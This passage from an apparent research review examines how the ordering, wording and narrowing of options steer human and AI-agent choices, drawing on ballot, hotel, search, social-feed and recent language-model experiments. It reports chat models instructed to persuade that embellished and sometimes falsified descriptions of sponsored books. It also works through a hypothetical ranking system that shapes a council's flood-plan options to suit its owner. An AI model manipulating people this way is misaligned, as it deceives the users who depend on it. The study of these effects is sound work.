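For example, half of all councils might choose the embankment 50% of the time when they read how many houses stay dry, and 30% of the time when they read how many flood. The other half might react the opposite way. A trial that assigned the wordings at random would show no effect, because 40% would choose the embankment with either wording. A system that could tell the two kinds of council apart could raise the share to 50% by showing each council the wording that makes it more likely to choose the embankment, or lower it to 30% by showing the other wording. If the system tried to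 raise the share and identified a council's type correctly with probability q, the share would be 30 + 20q per cent, which is 40% at q = 0.5 (pure guessing) and 45% at q = 0.75.

How much a system could gain by personalising its display depends on how often people react in opposite directions. The meta-analyses can't show this, because the variation Maier and colleagues found is between studies, which differ in their settings and methods as well as their participants. If nearly everyone leans the same way, as they seem to in the disease problem, the best display for one reader is usually the best for all, and personalising it adds little. The system would also have to predict each person's reaction, and a later section covers experiments on whether current AI can do this.

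Even without personalising anything, a system can beat the average effect by testing many wordings and keeping the best. The 1.4-point figure is an average over wordings that people thought worth trying. If the true effects of 100 possible wordings followed a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 points and a standard deviation of three (an assumption made here only for illustration), the best wording would have an effect of about nine points. Testing each wording on 1,000 readers and keeping the apparent winner would give an effect of about eight points, because some of the winner's lead would be luck. A large shopping site can quickly find the 100,000 readers this requires. A tool that ranks flood plans for town councils might not have that many users in its lifetime, so it would need to learn from people's choices on other subjects or test wordings on simulated readers.

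## Field evidence on order and position

A position effect is the change in how often people choose an option that is due only to its place in the list. Click records alone can't be used to measure it when a system ranks better options higher, because people would click on those options more often wherever they appeared. Suppose 30% of councils click on the plan at the top of a list and 10% click on the plan in second place. If 22% would still click on the top plan if it were in second place, position accounts for eight of the 20 points and quality for the other 12. But the click records would look the same if position accounted for all 20 points or for none.

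To separate the two, someone has to change the order for reasons unrelated to quality. Election officials, a travel site and an economics newsletter have all done this, mostly without planning an experiment.

### Candidates on a ballot

California has used a lottery to order the names on its ballots since 1975. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a container, and the order of the letters determines the order of the candidates. For statewide offices the names then rotate through 80 districts, with the candidate at the top in one district moving to the bottom in the next. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, compared the votes that 473 candidates received in districts where they came first with the votes they received elsewhere, in elections from 1978 to 2002. The average gains from first place, in percentage points,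 were as follows:

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarians | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, ballot order had no detectable effect on Democratic or Republican candidates, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a gain of up to about one percentage point. Voters can learn most of what they want to know about these candidates from the party label. In primaries, where everyone on the ballot has the same party label, being listed first helped candidates of every party, and it helped more when there were more candidates. In seven of the 59 primaries, the advantage may have been larger than the winner's margin over the runner-up.

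An earlier study had found a much larger effect, a gain of 9.5 points for George W. Bush in California in 2000 when he was listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai traced this to the lottery, in which officials draw the letters only once per election. With seven candidates, each comes first in only 11 or 12 districts. The districts that listed Bush first happened to have more registered Republicans, and the share of registered Republicans varied with his ballot position in almost the same pattern as his votes. Voters had registered before the election, so ballot order can't have caused the registration pattern. Comparing first place with all other places reduced the estimate to about one point, which was not statistically significant. A guide to ballot design from the Center for Civic Design (2025) still gives the ten-point figure as the largest known effect.

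The extra votes from being listed first don't always change who wins. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, cite a study of 595 Australian contests. In 40 of them, the estimated advantage of being listed first exceeded the winner's margin, but the winner had been listed first in only five of those. Meredith and Salant therefore counted winners directly, using 7,846 elections for California city councils and school boards, where names don't rotate and the same candidate is at the top of every ballot in a contest.

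Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order had no effect. The expected rate is that high because many of these elections fill two or three seats. Being listed first turned about one in ten expected defeats into victories. In contests between two candidates for one seat, the candidate listed first won 53.1% of the time. Most of the extra victories would otherwise have gone to candidates in the middle of the ballot, who won 2.5 percentage points less often than expected.

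Strong candidates gained more from being listed first than weak ones did. The top position raised incumbents' chances by two points more than newcomers'. In contests with five or more candidates, it added about 2.5 points to weak candidates' vote share and 4.4 points to strong candidates'. So the effect probably doesn't come only from voters who pick the top name without reading it, since they would help every candidate equally. Winners who had been listed first were more likely than other winners to lose the next election, which fits with ballot order having put some weaker candidates into office.

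A council that ranks several plans instead of choosing one may respond to order differently. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* studied mayoral and congressional elections in 2022 and found that any single position on the ballot seemed to matter less when voters ranked the candidates. But some voters rank in a visual pattern, such as straight down the page, and these patterns can affect the result even if officials randomise the order of names.

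### Hotels in random order

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed hotels in random order to about a third of the people in a sample of 166,036 searches. The rest saw the order that Expedia's algorithm produced. In *The Power of Rankings*, a doctoral dissertation that she later published as an article, Ursu (2016) used the random lists to measure the effect of position alone.

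Users clicked on only about 4% of the hotels on these lists. A hotel in the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below twentieth place, and a hotel in places six to ten was 2.7 points more likely. Once people had clicked on a hotel, its place on the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it, so position affected bookings by affecting which hotels people looked at.

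On the lists that Expedia's algorithm had ordered, people who clicked on a hotel near the top were also more likely to book it, probably because the algorithm had ranked hotels that suited them higher. Without the random lists, a researcher might have concluded that a high position itself makes people more willing to buy.

Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia sometimes put an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel in fifth place, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. Expedia still ranked that hotel fifth among the regular listings, so users had no new reason to doubt its quality, but they had to go slightly further to reach it. Its chance of a click fell by about two percentage points. The data don't include clicks on the advertisement, so some users may have clicked on that instead, but the drop also appeared among people who went on to click on hotels further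 down.

The published version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that going one place further down the list costs the user the equivalent of $1.92 on average. Ursu's dissertation had put the figure at $2.64, and earlier studies without randomly ordered lists had found values as high as $35. The Expedia data leave out everyone who saw a list and clicked on nothing, and they include a larger share of searches that ended in a booking than Expedia's real traffic does.

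As on the ballot, good options gained the most from a high position. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used the same random lists and found that moving up helped cheaper and higher-starred hotels more than others. Each place higher raised the chance of a click by about 0.08 percentage points for a hotel with unattractive features, twice that for a typical hotel, and more than three times that for a very attractive one.

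A site that earns a share of every booking would have to consider how much each hotel gains from first place, as well as its price. Suppose the site lists a $100 hotel and a $150 hotel, and moving from second place to first would bring the cheap hotel three more bookings per 100 users but the expensive one only one more. Putting the expensive hotel first would gain $150 in bookings and lose $300, so the site would do better with the cheap hotel on top. If each hotel gained three bookings from first place, the site would do better with the expensive one on top, gaining $450 and losing $300.

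Greminger estimated from a model of users' searches that an order chosen for revenue would earn up to 15% more than a random one. It would also raise users' welfare by up to 0.92%, compared with 0.98% for the order that served them best. So even an order optimised for revenue can be nearly harmless when the owner earns money by selling people things they want. The owner of the flood-plan system described earlier earned most from the plans the council liked least, and so had no such reason to put the council's favourites first.

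### Economics papers in a weekly email

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends out a weekly email listing new working papers. For years, their order was effectively random. *It's Good to be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2015) compared how papers in different positions on the list fared. According to a summary by the Stockholm School of Economics, being listed first increased a paper's views by 33%, its downloads by 29% and its later citations by 27%.

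Further down the list, each lower place brought a paper fewer views and downloads but made no difference to citations. The last paper did better than those just above it. The pattern also held among readers in academic institutions, who know the subject and have a professional interest in finding the best papers. Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy readers skim the first few titles and stop.

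The effect on citations lasted well after readers chose which papers to open. A reader who opens a paper because it came first can cite it months later, after forgetting where it was in the email. But readers can cite more than one paper, and opening one takes little effort, so they have less reason to read to the end than a council that can build only one flood plan.

### Search results

Thorsten Joachims, Laura Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they searched with Google (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). Participants looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. When the researchers secretly swapped these two results for some participants, those participants still clicked more often on the one shown first, so relevance alone couldn't explain the clicks.

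Other participants saw the ten results in reverse order. They clicked less often, and the average position of their clicks moved from about 2.7 to about 4.0. The experiment was small, but this shift shows that people used both position and quality. The average wouldn't have moved if they had followed position alone, and it would have moved to near the bottom if they had judged only by quality.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in its search results. The Commission's evidence showed that, among ordinary results on desktop computers, the ten on the first page received about 95% of all clicks, the top result about 35%, and the first result on the second page about 1%. Like any record of clicks, these figures alone don't separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance. But the Commission also cited evidence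 that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, even though the result itself was the same.

The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024. The rulings mean that, in the EU, a dominant company can break competition law by showing its own service prominently while pushing rivals down the page. They don't settle how large position effects are, because the judges were deciding whether Google had abused its dominance of the search market.

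### Search rankings and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results can change people's political preferences as well as what they click on. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In four of the experiments, Americans chose between the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom most of them knew little about.

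In experiments by Epstein and Robertson, participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said how they would vote, and spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine before answering again. Everyone could reach the same 30 real web pages, but in different orders. Some saw the pages favouring one candidate first and those favouring the other last, while others saw the reverse or a mixed order. Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more, and that including a result for the other candidate near the top could keep anyone from noticing the bias.

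These percentages are relative increases in the number of people who would vote for the candidate the ranking favours. If 50 out of 100 people support that candidate beforehand, a 20% shift raises the number to 60, an increase of ten percentage points.

The effect on a whole election would be smaller still. Suppose 80 out of 100 voters use the internet and eight of those are undecided, with four leaning each way. A 20% shift would change the split from 4–4 to 4.8–3.2 and move the margin by 1.6 points. That could decide a close election, but the estimate holds only if all eight rely on one biased search engine, hear nothing to the contrary and still hold the same view when they vote. Epstein and Robertson's experiments couldn't test these conditions because none measured votes in an election. Even the Indian one, run online during the country's 2014 election, measured only how participants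 said they would vote.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment online and tested whether warnings would reduce the effect. Their three experiments had 3,600 participants in 39 countries. Without a warning, preferences shifted by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment. A warning that the results were biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed one to 13.8%. People who saw warnings spent more time on results lower down. The effect disappeared completely only when the results alternated between pages favouring one candidate and pages favouring the other.

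The warnings in this experiment correctly described the problem on the screen. A ranking system that is steering a council is unlikely to give it such warnings, and even the participants who were warned moved a good deal towards the favoured candidate.

Epstein presented the work to the US Senate in *America's Digital Shield* (2023). The similar results in 2015 and 2017 support it, but the same researchers led both studies. The claims about who is most vulnerable are weaker. A conference paper by Epstein and Robertson (2016) mentions shifts of up to 80% in some demographic groups. However, The Journalist's Resource, a research digest for reporters, notes that the most vulnerable groups differed from one experiment to the next. When researchers divide a sample into many small groups, a few will show very large shifts by chance.

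An independent team, Tim Draws, Nava Tintarev and colleagues, got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They published their analysis plan in advance, then gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Opinions changed by about the same amount whatever the order. Further analysis suggested that people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined.

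Both sets of results could be right. If people adopt the view they encounter most often, order matters when it determines which pages they open, but much less when they read most of the list anyway. Participants choosing between unfamiliar foreign politicians also had less reason to resist the effect of order than people who already had opinions.

### Ranked feeds and AI summaries

Social media feeds are ranked lists. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues rearranged the feeds of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved them up for some users and down for others. After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had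 changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when the posts moved down and colder when they moved up. This change was much smaller than the shifts on the mock search engine, but it happened on a real platform, to people with established political views.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to a chronological feed or an algorithmic one for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on some issues in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following accounts they had started to follow while using the algorithmic feed. The algorithm also selects posts from accounts that users don't follow, so the study measures the combined effect of selection and order.

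AI search summaries, which answer a question above the ordinary results, may be making lower-ranked results matter even less. The Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary and in 15% of searches without one, and they clicked on a source inside the summary only 1% of the time. The difference may not be due entirely to the summaries, because Google doesn't show them at random and the questions that produce one may be easier to answer without opening a page. A model also chooses the sources for each summary, and its choice may depend on the order in which it reads them.

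### Why position matters

People may favour the top of a list because they don't look further down, because they take a high rank as a sign of quality, or because they get tired of comparing. All three produce the same pattern of clicks, but they make different predictions about short lists and important decisions. Suppose all the plans on a list are equally good, and that readers follow one of these rules:

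- **Stopping early:** After each plan, a reader goes on to the next with probability 0.8, then picks at random from the plans read so far. When the stakes are high, the probability rises to 0.98.
- **Trusting the rank:** Three readers in ten take the top plan because they assume the system put the best one first. The rest choose at random.
- **Tiring:** A tired reader gives up and takes the top plan, and the others choose at random. Each plan on the list adds three percentage points to the chance of this. High stakes double the reading for each plan, so each adds six points.

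The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of readers who choose the top plan and the bottom one.

| Rule | Two plans, low stakes | Two plans, high stakes | Ten plans, low stakes | Ten plans, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | 20 | 2 | 39 | 5 |
| Trusting the rank | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tiring | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60 |

The figures are invented, and only the direction of each change matters. If people were stopping early, high stakes nearly remove the effect of order, because people now read on. If people trust the rank and have no better way to judge the plans, high stakes leave the effect unchanged. If careful reading tires people, high stakes can make the effect worse. In that last case, tiredness can also carry over from other business, so a list of two plans would have the same effect as a list of ten if the council had already assessed eight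 plans for something else that evening.

The hotel data best fit the explanation that people stop looking early, since pushing a hotel down one place reduced its clicks even though its rank among the hotels stayed the same. The students' eye movements are better evidence of trust in the ranking, because the students looked at the top two results about equally and still preferred the first. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson, 2016) compared California voters who met the same contest after different numbers of other decisions. Those who had already made more decisions were more likely to skip the contest, vote for the status quo or choose the first name, which suggests that they were tired.

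Local elections fit none of these rules perfectly. The advantage of first place grew with the number of candidates, as it would if people stopped early or got tired. But Meredith and Salant tested a common version of stopping early, in which voters go down the ballot and choose the first candidates who seem good enough. In an election with two or three seats, voters who know they have several votes will still have one left when they reach the second name, so the first two candidates should do equally well. The first won about seven percentage points more often than the second. Some voters may not have known they could vote more than once, but in one school board election with three seats, about two-thirds of those who voted used all three votes.

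A council spending millions on flood defences will probably read all ten plans on its list, which removes much of the effect of readers stopping early. It may still trust the ranking, which would be reasonable if the system had usually been right. If the system puts the better of two plans first 95% of the time, a council that can't tell them apart should follow the order. But a better record also gives the system more influence in the few cases where it puts the worse plan first.

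## Experiments with AI systems that select or describe options

Most of the lists in those studies came from a lottery, an older sorting algorithm or a researcher's plan. A language model can also write a description of each option and tailor it to each reader. In several recent experiments, a language model chose, ordered or described the options shown to a person, but only some of these experiments separate the effect of the display from the effect of explicit advice.

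### Sponsored books in a chat window

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly and randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

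| Display | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

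(The score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.)

The chat with neutral descriptions is the closest of the five to a ranking system. A fixed rule put the sponsored book first in a row of suggestions, and the assistant used the catalogue's description of every book. Sponsored books gained 6.8 percentage points over chance. They had no reliable gain on the search page, although the 4.4-point difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

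Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points. That figure doesn't measure how far true descriptions alone would steer people, because the model could also recommend books openly and tailor its arguments to the reader. Some of what it wrote was also untrue. Outright false claims were three points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, and embellishment was 43 points more common.

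Still, much of what the models did could also be done in a plain list of options. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. They also attached warnings and caveats to the rivals far more often, and gave many of them flat, brief descriptions. These last two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did, but this is only a correlation, since the models picked their own tactics in each conversation. A ranking system could use the same kind of tactic on a council without recommending anything, by listing the construction risks of every flood plan except one.

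The label and warning cut the sponsored share by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On Epstein and Robertson's mock search engine, warnings removed between two-fifths and two-thirds of the shift. A warning may help less when the promotion is part of the advice than when it comes only from the order of links, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

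Participants could then swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion produced real conviction. It could equally mean that most people cared little about any of the books, since about two-thirds of participants preferred one dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40. After the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat with neutral descriptions. A council choosing flood defences has stronger preferences and more time, so the 61% figure is a poor guide to what would happen there.

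### Narrowing the options to help the person choosing

Selection can also improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player picked one burning square to put out, while the fire spread at random to healthy squares nearby. The score was the number of squares still healthy at the end.

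The system used an AI trained on the game to decide which burning squares the player could pick. It worked in three steps:

1. The AI scored every burning square by how much putting it out now would help over the rest of the game.
2. The system rescaled the scores so that the worst square had 0 and the best had 1.
3. It let the player choose among the squares whose scores were within a distance ε of the best, and greyed out the rest.

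The player can choose only the AI's top-scoring square when ε = 0, and any burning square when ε = 1. The system added a small random bonus to every score except the top one. This made the average result change smoothly with ε, so the researchers could search for the best ε efficiently. Their algorithm tried a few widely spaced values, dropped the ranges that did clearly worse, and tested more values in the others.

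Players did best when ε was about 0.1, performing 29.65% better than people with no restriction and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The measure is roughly the number of squares lost to the fire, so players with the narrower choice saved about three in ten of the squares that unaided players lost.

This experiment isolates selection better than the book experiment, because the system gave no advice and described no options. It also intervened more strongly than an ordinary ranked list does, because the player couldn't reopen a greyed-out square. In the terms used earlier, the system removed options instead of nudging. Straitouri and colleagues note that they tested only one toy game, with the same ε in every situation.

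The approach grew out of the group's work on classification, in which an expert picks the right label for each case. The system helps by showing a prediction set, a short list of labels that might be right. One way to build this set is conformal prediction. Engineers look at the scores the AI gave the correct labels in past cases and set a cut-off that, say, 95% of those labels would have passed. For each new case, the expert sees every label above the cut-off. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the right label will be on the list about 95% of the time.

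A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to leave out the right answer. In an invented example, an expert who sees all ten labels is right 70% of the time. If a cut-off keeps the right label in 95% of cases, the expert might pick it in 80% of those, for an overall accuracy of 76%. If a tighter cut-off keeps it in only 80% of cases, the expert might pick it in 92% of those, but overall accuracy would fall to about 74%. The best cut-off therefore depends on how well people choose from lists of each length, which engineers have to measure.

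The fire game has the same trade-off. The design's settings include leaving everything to the AI and leaving everything to the person, so the best setting can't do worse on average than either. But this is guaranteed only for the result that the engineers measure. In the fire game, both the AI's scores and the choice of ε served the player's own goal.

The table uses the five flood plans from the formal models to show what happens when the AI serves its owner's interests instead of the council's. It lists each plan's value to the council and to the owner, with both sets of values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

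| Plan | Value to the council, rescaled | Value to the system, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Embankment | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pumping station | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Buyout | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Storage basin | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Dredging | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With ε = 0.4, a system that scores plans by their value to the council shows the embankment and the pumping station, and the council takes the embankment, which is worth 9 to it. If the system scores plans by their value to its owner, it shows dredging and the storage basin. The council takes the basin, which is worth 5 to it, because it likes the basin slightly better than its old defences. Tuning ε on the owner's results would ensure this outcome by settling on a value between 0 and 1, where the owner gets 8. At ε = 0 the list contains only dredging, which the council would refuse, and at ε = 1 the council would find the embankment.

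### Predicting how one person will react

To show each reader the most effective wording, an AI must predict how that reader will respond to different wordings. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested part of this ability. A chatbot gave each of 1,648 people one of six classic decision problems. Three of the problems, including a version of the disease problem, concerned framing, and three concerned status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is already in place.

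Before presenting the problem, the chatbot asked either easy questions, such as whether the person liked pop music, or hard ones that required remembering and comparing several musicians' fees and ratings. The hard conversation strengthened framing effects in two of the three framing problems. If choices in the disease problem split evenly overall, the effect after the easy conversation would correspond to about 45% of people choosing an option under one wording and 55% under the other. After the hard conversation, those shares would be 32% and 68%. The hard conversation didn't change status quo bias. These results suggest that an assistant that tires its user before showing a list could make the list's wording influence the user's choice more, even if the earlier conversation was about something else.

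Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision, and asked the models to predict the participant's choice. GPT-4.1, the most human-like of the models overall, was right between 48% and 76% of the time, depending on the problem. Including the conversation raised its accuracy from 47% to 63% in a choice between public transport and a car, and from 62% to 76% in an investment decision. Including it made little difference in the other four problems.

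These gains seem to have come from the chatbot's side of the conversation, which was the same for everyone in a group, rather than from what individuals said. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, the model's accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can also be high without any insight into individuals. If 70% of people choose one option, always predicting that option is right 70% of the time.

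Even a perfect forecast of choices wouldn't show who is susceptible to framing. Someone who takes the certain programme when the description counts lives saved might also have taken it when the description counted deaths. Susceptibility is the difference between a person's choices under the two descriptions, and each participant saw only one. Measuring it would require giving people both versions, far enough apart that they don't just repeat their first answer, or finding groups who react differently and checking the pattern on new people. This experiment gives little reason to think that a short conversation about music would let a system tell apart the two kinds of council in the earlier example. A shopping site with years of someone's purchases has much better data to work from.

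A designer could instead test wordings on simulated readers, as an earlier section suggested for tools with few users. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 reproduced the presence or absence of a bias in nine of 12 comparisons, and in the other three it showed a bias that the human participants didn't. But it greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. In the disease problem after the easy conversation, the effect on its simulated participants was equivalent to shares of about 11% and 89% under the two wordings. Simulation might help find wordings worth testing, but it would give a very poor estimate of how many real people they would sway. Newer models weren't better. With the same prompt, GPT-5 matched the human pattern in only four of the 12 comparisons.

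In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict which form of transport people chose in a Swiss travel survey. Two models built to pick from a fixed set of options, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, were less accurate than both the best chat model tested and conventional statistical models fitted to travellers' past choices.

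### Rankings that depend on the order of the input

A language model that ranks options must read them in some order and wording, and both can change its scores. Jev is a good test case because it does little except score. It takes a description of a situation, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without explanation. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 of Jev's responses in the week to 5 October 2026.

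In one task, Jev chose between two equally expensive safety programmes. One removed a single risk completely, and the other prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 249 of 250 responses when that programme was listed second, but in only 164 of 250 when it was listed first, a difference of 34 percentage points.

Suppose a ranking system of this sort reads flood plans in the order engineers filed them. That order may affect the plans' scores, and so their ranking, even if the system displays them strictly by score. If councils trust the ranking, the filing order changes what they build, although this isn't optimised steering.

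Order doesn't always matter this much. In the original version of the safety task, reversing the options had less than a five-point effect on how often Jev ranked the weakest programme last. Imperatrice and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which rotating the answers left Jev's accuracy on exam questions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that rephrasing the question in the travel task could reduce Jev's sensitivity to order. A designer therefore can't test a model on one kind of question and assume that its rankings will be stable on another.

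Wording had little effect on which answer Jev selected in the disease problem. Jev chose the certain programme every time when the description counted lives saved, and 97% of the time when it counted deaths. Wording had a much larger effect on the probabilities behind those choices. Switching from lives saved to deaths raised the risky programme's probability by about 34 percentage points, from roughly 5 to 40%. In an adapted version of the problem, the same switch lowered it by about 11 points.

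These hidden shifts in the scores matter when software uses them for more than picking the top option. A system might show every option with a probability of at least 20%. In the original problem, it would show only the certain programme under one wording and both programmes under the other, even though Jev's favourite stayed the same. With more options, shifts of this size could easily change which ones the system shows.

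Imperatrice and colleagues also found that success on famous puzzles can be misleading. In one well-known problem, people often judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 responses but an adapted version incorrectly in all 500. Over 30 further versions, it made the mistake 54% of the time. It may have succeeded on the original because that problem appeared often in its training data.

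It was less easily influenced than people in some other tests. It suggested a sentence for a shoplifter that was 0.3 months longer when it read that two dice had totaled 9 than when it read that they had totaled 3. In an earlier experiment with the same two numbers, the difference among human participants was 2.5 months.

### When another AI makes the choice

Someone who gets a ranked list may ask an AI agent to choose from it, in which case the list can steer the choice only by influencing the agent. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models as shoppers. Each agent opened the pages of two similar products and put one in the basket, with no instructions about what its user wanted. The researchers varied the order of the pages and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!". Thirty people did the same task, making 50 choices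 each.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a product that had each feature.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher customer rating | Lower price | Added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

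GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it saw first almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second. Only the messages had a statistically significant effect on people's choices. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, the messages shifted some models' choices much more, including GPT-5's by 53 points. No people took part in that version, so the most extreme results have no human comparison.

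Large effects of rating and price aren't necessarily a fault. A shopper who always buys the better-rated product is following a simple rule, and 30 people with different priorities will look less sensitive to rating and price on average even if each is consistent. Agents also followed their users' preferences closely when they knew them. Expert recommendations lost nearly all their effect when the profile described a user who distrusted experts. The effect of page order is harder to defend, because a product's position gives the agent no information about the product. Not all of the messages are nudges in the sense used here, since "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the price.

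Newer models remain easy to influence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop, where they chose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning before acting for half of the agents and set it high for the other half.

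| Display | Chose the target, no reasoning | Chose the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | about 49% |
| Target already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Target labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Each product was the target for half of the agents, so differences in quality cancel out. Reasoning slightly weakened the default's effect and strengthened the label's. The stronger label effect makes sense, because customer satisfaction is relevant and the agents had little other information. Following the default is harder to justify, since the agents' instructions were to select the products they preferred.

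Halimeh and colleagues adapted their shop from an experiment with people, but they compare the agents with one another rather than with people. The meta-analysis of 58 default experiments described earlier allows a rough comparison. Its average effect would raise the share choosing the default option from 50% to about 77%, while the default in the simulated shop raised the share to between 86% and 92%. Because the tasks differ, this only hints that agents follow defaults more than people do.

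Agents may also make many people's choices more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own selections with those of a general agent and an agent given a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. It reports that using agents makes choices less diverse and closer to what is popular. If agents chose for hundreds of councils, a small bias could push all of them in the same direction, whereas differences between human councillors might partly cancel out.

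Sellers have a reason to write for AI systems that choose products. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a change to a display that systematically influences AI agents without making the display materially worse for people. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for mecha-nudges in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers.

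Their method measures how well the text of a listing predicts an AI's decision about it. They had GPT-5-mini mark listings as "select" or "pass", then balanced the sample so that half had each mark, which left one bit of uncertainty about the mark of an unread listing. For listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a second model trained on the texts and marks could remove 0.645 bits of that uncertainty. For later listings, it could remove 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the largest possible increase. In a parallel study of human decisions, the text of later listings was no more predictive than that of earlier ones, and perhaps slightly less.

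A text can make either selection or rejection easier to predict, so the increase doesn't mean that the AI selected more products. Frey and Ethayarajh ruled out some simple explanations. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings added only 0.018 bits, and descriptions of medicines, which follow fixed templates, showed no increase over the same period. But Frey and Ethayarajh didn't run an experiment that changed what sellers wrote, and GPT-5-mini in 2026 is only a stand-in for whatever agents shoppers used in earlier years. The result is consistent with sellers adapting to AI, deliberately or by copying successful competitors, but doesn't prove that they did.

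If sellers do adapt, they can steer choices through a ranking system that reads their descriptions. A construction firm could learn which phrases move its embankment up the list, even if those phrases mean nothing to the councillors. This could happen without the system having any goal of its own, and its designers might never notice.

### A missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a strong model on a reward for its ranking alone. In the book experiment, a fixed rule placed the sponsored books, while the persuasive models followed a written instruction and could say almost anything. In the fire game, the researchers adjusted a single number based on players' results. The outcome-driven system described earlier falls between these cases, because it would learn from people's choices but could only select and order accurate descriptions.

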